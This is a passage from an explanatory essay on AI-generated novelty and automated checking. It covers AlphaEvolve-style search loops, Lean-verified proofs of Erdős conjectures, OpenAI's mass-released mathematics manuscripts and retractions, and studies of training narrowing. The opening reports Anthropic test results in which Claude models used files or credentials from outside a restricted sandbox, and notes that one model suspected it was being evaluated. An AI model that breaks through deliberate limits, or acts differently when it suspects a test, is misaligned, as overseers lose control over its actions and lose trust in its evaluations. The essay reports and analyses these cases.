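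Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and one of Yuan's co-authors, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, giving up when a task becomes difficult. Persistence helps a model get past obstacles, but some obstacles are limits that people put there on purpose. An agent can stop at every obstacle or at none, just as a chatbot can refuse too much or answer everything.

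OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It presumably met the company's standard, but OpenAI sets that standard itself.

Anthropic's tests suggest that models can quickly get better at staying within limits. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could not be solved from inside, so a model that stayed within the limits usually failed. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 came five months after Mythos 5.

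Even 3.1 per cent would be far too high for a model that carried out millions of such tasks unsupervised, although ordinary tasks rarely give a model such a strong reason to break the rules. The figure may also be low partly because the model suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

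## What changes when correctness can be checked?

In mathematics and programming, a mechanical check can replace a reader's taste by establishing whether a proof follows from the axioms or a program passes its tests. These fields are therefore a good test of Chomsky and colleagues' claim that true intelligence shows itself in improbable but insightful ideas. If a model proves a conjecture that experts have failed to prove for decades, the proof is improbable, and its correctness doesn't depend on whether raters liked it. Models produced several such proofs in 2026, though much of this success depended on checkers that separated the correct proofs from the failed attempts.

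### How a loop of proposals and tests works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps the rewrites that score well. Its applications range from data-centre scheduling to matrix multiplication, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process roughly as follows:

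1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and builds a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles each new program and runs the evaluator on it.
5. It adds the correct programs with the best scores to the database, discards the rest, and returns to step 2.

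*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar loop to a problem about grids of zeros and ones. In the simplest version, the aim is to fit in as many ones as possible without any two rows having ones in the same two columns. For a 3×3 grid, an evaluator might score four proposals like this:

| Proposal | Ones | Breaks the rule? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
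| Ones everywhere | 9 | Yes | 0 |
| Ones on the diagonal only | 3 | No | 3 |
| Ones everywhere except the diagonal | 6 | No | 6 |
| Program crashes | none | not applicable | 0 |

The evaluator only counts ones and compares rows, so it can easily score even large grids, for which the best possible answer is often unknown.

Most proposals can be bad without doing harm. Suppose one in 10,000 is good. A chatbot with that record would be useless, because its users would see all the failures. A loop that tries 50,000 proposals will find about five good ones, and if the evaluator is perfect, nobody has to read the rest. Developers can therefore encourage strange proposals, and the main drawback is the computing time.

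But the evaluator has to be extremely reliable. If it accepted one in every 1,000 bad proposals, it would let through about 50 bad ones along with the five good ones, and 91 per cent of the proposals it accepted would be bad. Reward models for fiction make far more mistakes than that, so the same method works much less well for stories.

A loop that kept only the highest-scoring programs could also collapse, because every program in the database might soon descend from the same early success. AlphaEvolve counters this with techniques such as MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, for example the best short one and the best long one. A long program that scores 5 can then survive beside a short one that scores 6, and a later version of the long program might score 8. *AgentDiscover* (2026), a newer system, lets the model direct the search and periodically clears the text the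 model is working from, partly to help it find new ideas.

People still have to say what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. A program can also do well on the evaluator's data and badly elsewhere, so *CVEvolve* (2026) recommends guarding against this with separate test data.

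### Open problems under a fixed budget

Most mathematical problems require a proof of a general statement, which a program can't score by counting. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes many of these proofs checkable. Someone writes the proof as Lean code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026, so no model could have memorised a complete solution. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

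A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

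Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It resolved five conjectures in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Where it succeeded more than once, they compared the arguments:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |
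| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Astra found several different correct solutions to two of the problems, which is direct evidence that a model's outputs can be both varied and correct. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that they compared the solutions only superficially, and that mathematicians often disagree about when two proofs are really the same.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The attempt cost $405, so it didn't count towards the benchmark score.

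Astra also failed in all 172 completed attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom ran on 56 of the remaining conjectures. Without Lean, mathematicians might have had to look for the errors in many plausible but false proofs. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a large OpenAI release that month.

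### OpenAI's manuscripts and the later checks

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), so its claimed results cover roughly 9 per cent of them. OpenAI says that 63 per cent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases.

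Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within a day, OpenAI took back three of the manuscripts. A wrong sign had broken an argument in one of them, and with it a construction in the other two, which relied on the first (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

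The checking was still incomplete in late November. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

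A Lean proof can leave doubts too, because the code may prove something other than what the manuscript claims. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

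On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the model's output on two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI withheld it while a committee of physicists examined it, so outsiders can't yet assess that claim.

The most thoroughly checked of the famous results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the Lean statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

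Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof doesn't show what a model can do alone. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). Mathematicians can therefore be confident that a proof is correct before its author fully understands it.

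### Correct does not mean original

A checker can show whether a proof is correct, but not how much of it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

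That mistake can't happen with problems that really are open, but their solutions may still consist of familiar ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results, and Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had overlooked.

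Other solutions seem more original. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Such influence is good evidence of originality, but it can take years to appear, and no checker can measure it in advance.

Some projects ask experts to judge novelty directly. In the second round of First Proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 referees assessed 39 AI solutions to ten problems with unpublished human solutions. Two or three referees read each AI solution without knowing who had written it, and judged its novelty and exposition as well as its correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade. This tests acceptability more fully than Lean does, but people have to repeat the work for every new system.

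### Research ideas, where checking takes months

Ideas for experiments are harder to check, because someone has to carry them out. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in language processing to propose projects, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose others on the same topics. They used a language model to give all the proposals a similar style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from the model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel (about 5.6 out of 10, against 4.8 for the human ideas) and perhaps slightly less feasible.

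Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated for each topic were distinct. A single idea can therefore look original to a reviewer who doesn't see how often the model suggests it.

In 2025 the same three researchers published a follow-up in which 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other researchers then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

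The fall in effectiveness ratings is easy to explain, because reviewers could now see whether an idea had worked. The fall in novelty ratings is more surprising, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. Some of the first reviewers may have mistaken an unfamiliar combination of terms for a new idea. If so, preference training on ratings of proposals would reward ideas that merely sound original.

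The models in these studies are old, and newer ones may propose better projects. But the check took more than 4,300 hours of expert work for 43 ideas, so a developer could hardly use it to score thousands of proposals. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* makes a similar point about complex biology, clinical medicine and social science, which often lack cheap and clear evaluators.

### Does training on checked answers narrow a model?

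Developers also use checkers during training, by rewarding a model when a program marks its answer correct. This greatly improved models' accuracy on mathematics. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether this training also let models solve problems that their base models couldn't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30 per cent of attempts and a hard one in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the easy one 95 per cent of the time and never solves the hard one.

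| Model | Average success with 1 attempt | Average success with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 96% |
| Trained | 48% | 50% |

Training has tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but the base model does far better than the trained one when both have 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones as the number of attempts grew, in several families of models and on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models' reasoning was also fairly probable under the base models, which suggests that training had mostly made solutions the base models could already produce more frequent.

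One reply is that pass@k also rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, a common mathematics test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained model they examined did better even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain the results on programming, where a random program almost never passes the tests.

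Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and periodically updated the reference model used in the KL penalty. Their model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Narrowing seems common in ordinary training runs, but training on checked answers can also extend what a model can do.

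Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, argue that the training method determines what happens to the variety among correct solutions. They analyse three methods:

- **STaR** fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. In their equations, whichever solution starts ahead pulls further ahead until it dominates.
- **GRPO** gives equally correct solutions the same push, so their relative odds stay the same on average. But nothing protects a rare solution if chance keeps it out of a few batches of samples.
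- **DPO** pushes the probabilities of correct solutions towards equality. This doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas, because it treats each text separately. If one method has 100 possible wordings and another has ten, equal probabilities would give the first method 91 per cent of the total.

These results depend on how the equations represent training. If a model copied its own correct solutions perfectly, their relative odds would stay the same, so STaR need not converge on a single solution. For reinforcement learning, Sinha and colleagues' equation predicts that the more common of two solutions becomes relatively more likely even when both are correct. Karouzos and colleagues' results fit the prediction for GRPO better, since the Olmo models trained only by reinforcement learning lost little diversity.

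Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding two terms to the training objective. One rewards entropy, and the other penalises the model for concentrating on similar solutions. They prove that training then converges to a single stable mixture of solutions, which stays diverse if the developer chooses the terms well. But the proof assumes that training can adjust each solution's probability separately, and the developer still needs a good measure of similarity.

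A narrower range of outputs is a bigger drawback when a checker can easily discard failures. AlphaEvolve might therefore do better with a base model than with a preference-trained one, if the base model could follow the instructions well enough.

### How much credit does preference training deserve?

These successes show that novelty and correctness can coexist, but they provide little evidence about preference training. AlphaEvolve selects programs using an evaluator's scores, and Lean checks whether proofs are valid. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* notes that AlphaEvolve doesn't train its language models on the problem it is solving. The models still matter, because checking random strings of symbols wouldn't turn up a proof in any reasonable time. Preference training may help them follow instructions and write usable code. To measure its contribution,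 researchers could run the same loop with a model before and after preference training, and compare how many problems each version solved on the same budget.

A checker also covers only part of acceptability. According to Infobae, the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI slop". A Lean proof would not have made them easier to read. A checker enforces moral or social norms only if someone builds them into it. For example, an evaluator that scored programs by how many computers they broke into would select increasingly effective attacks.
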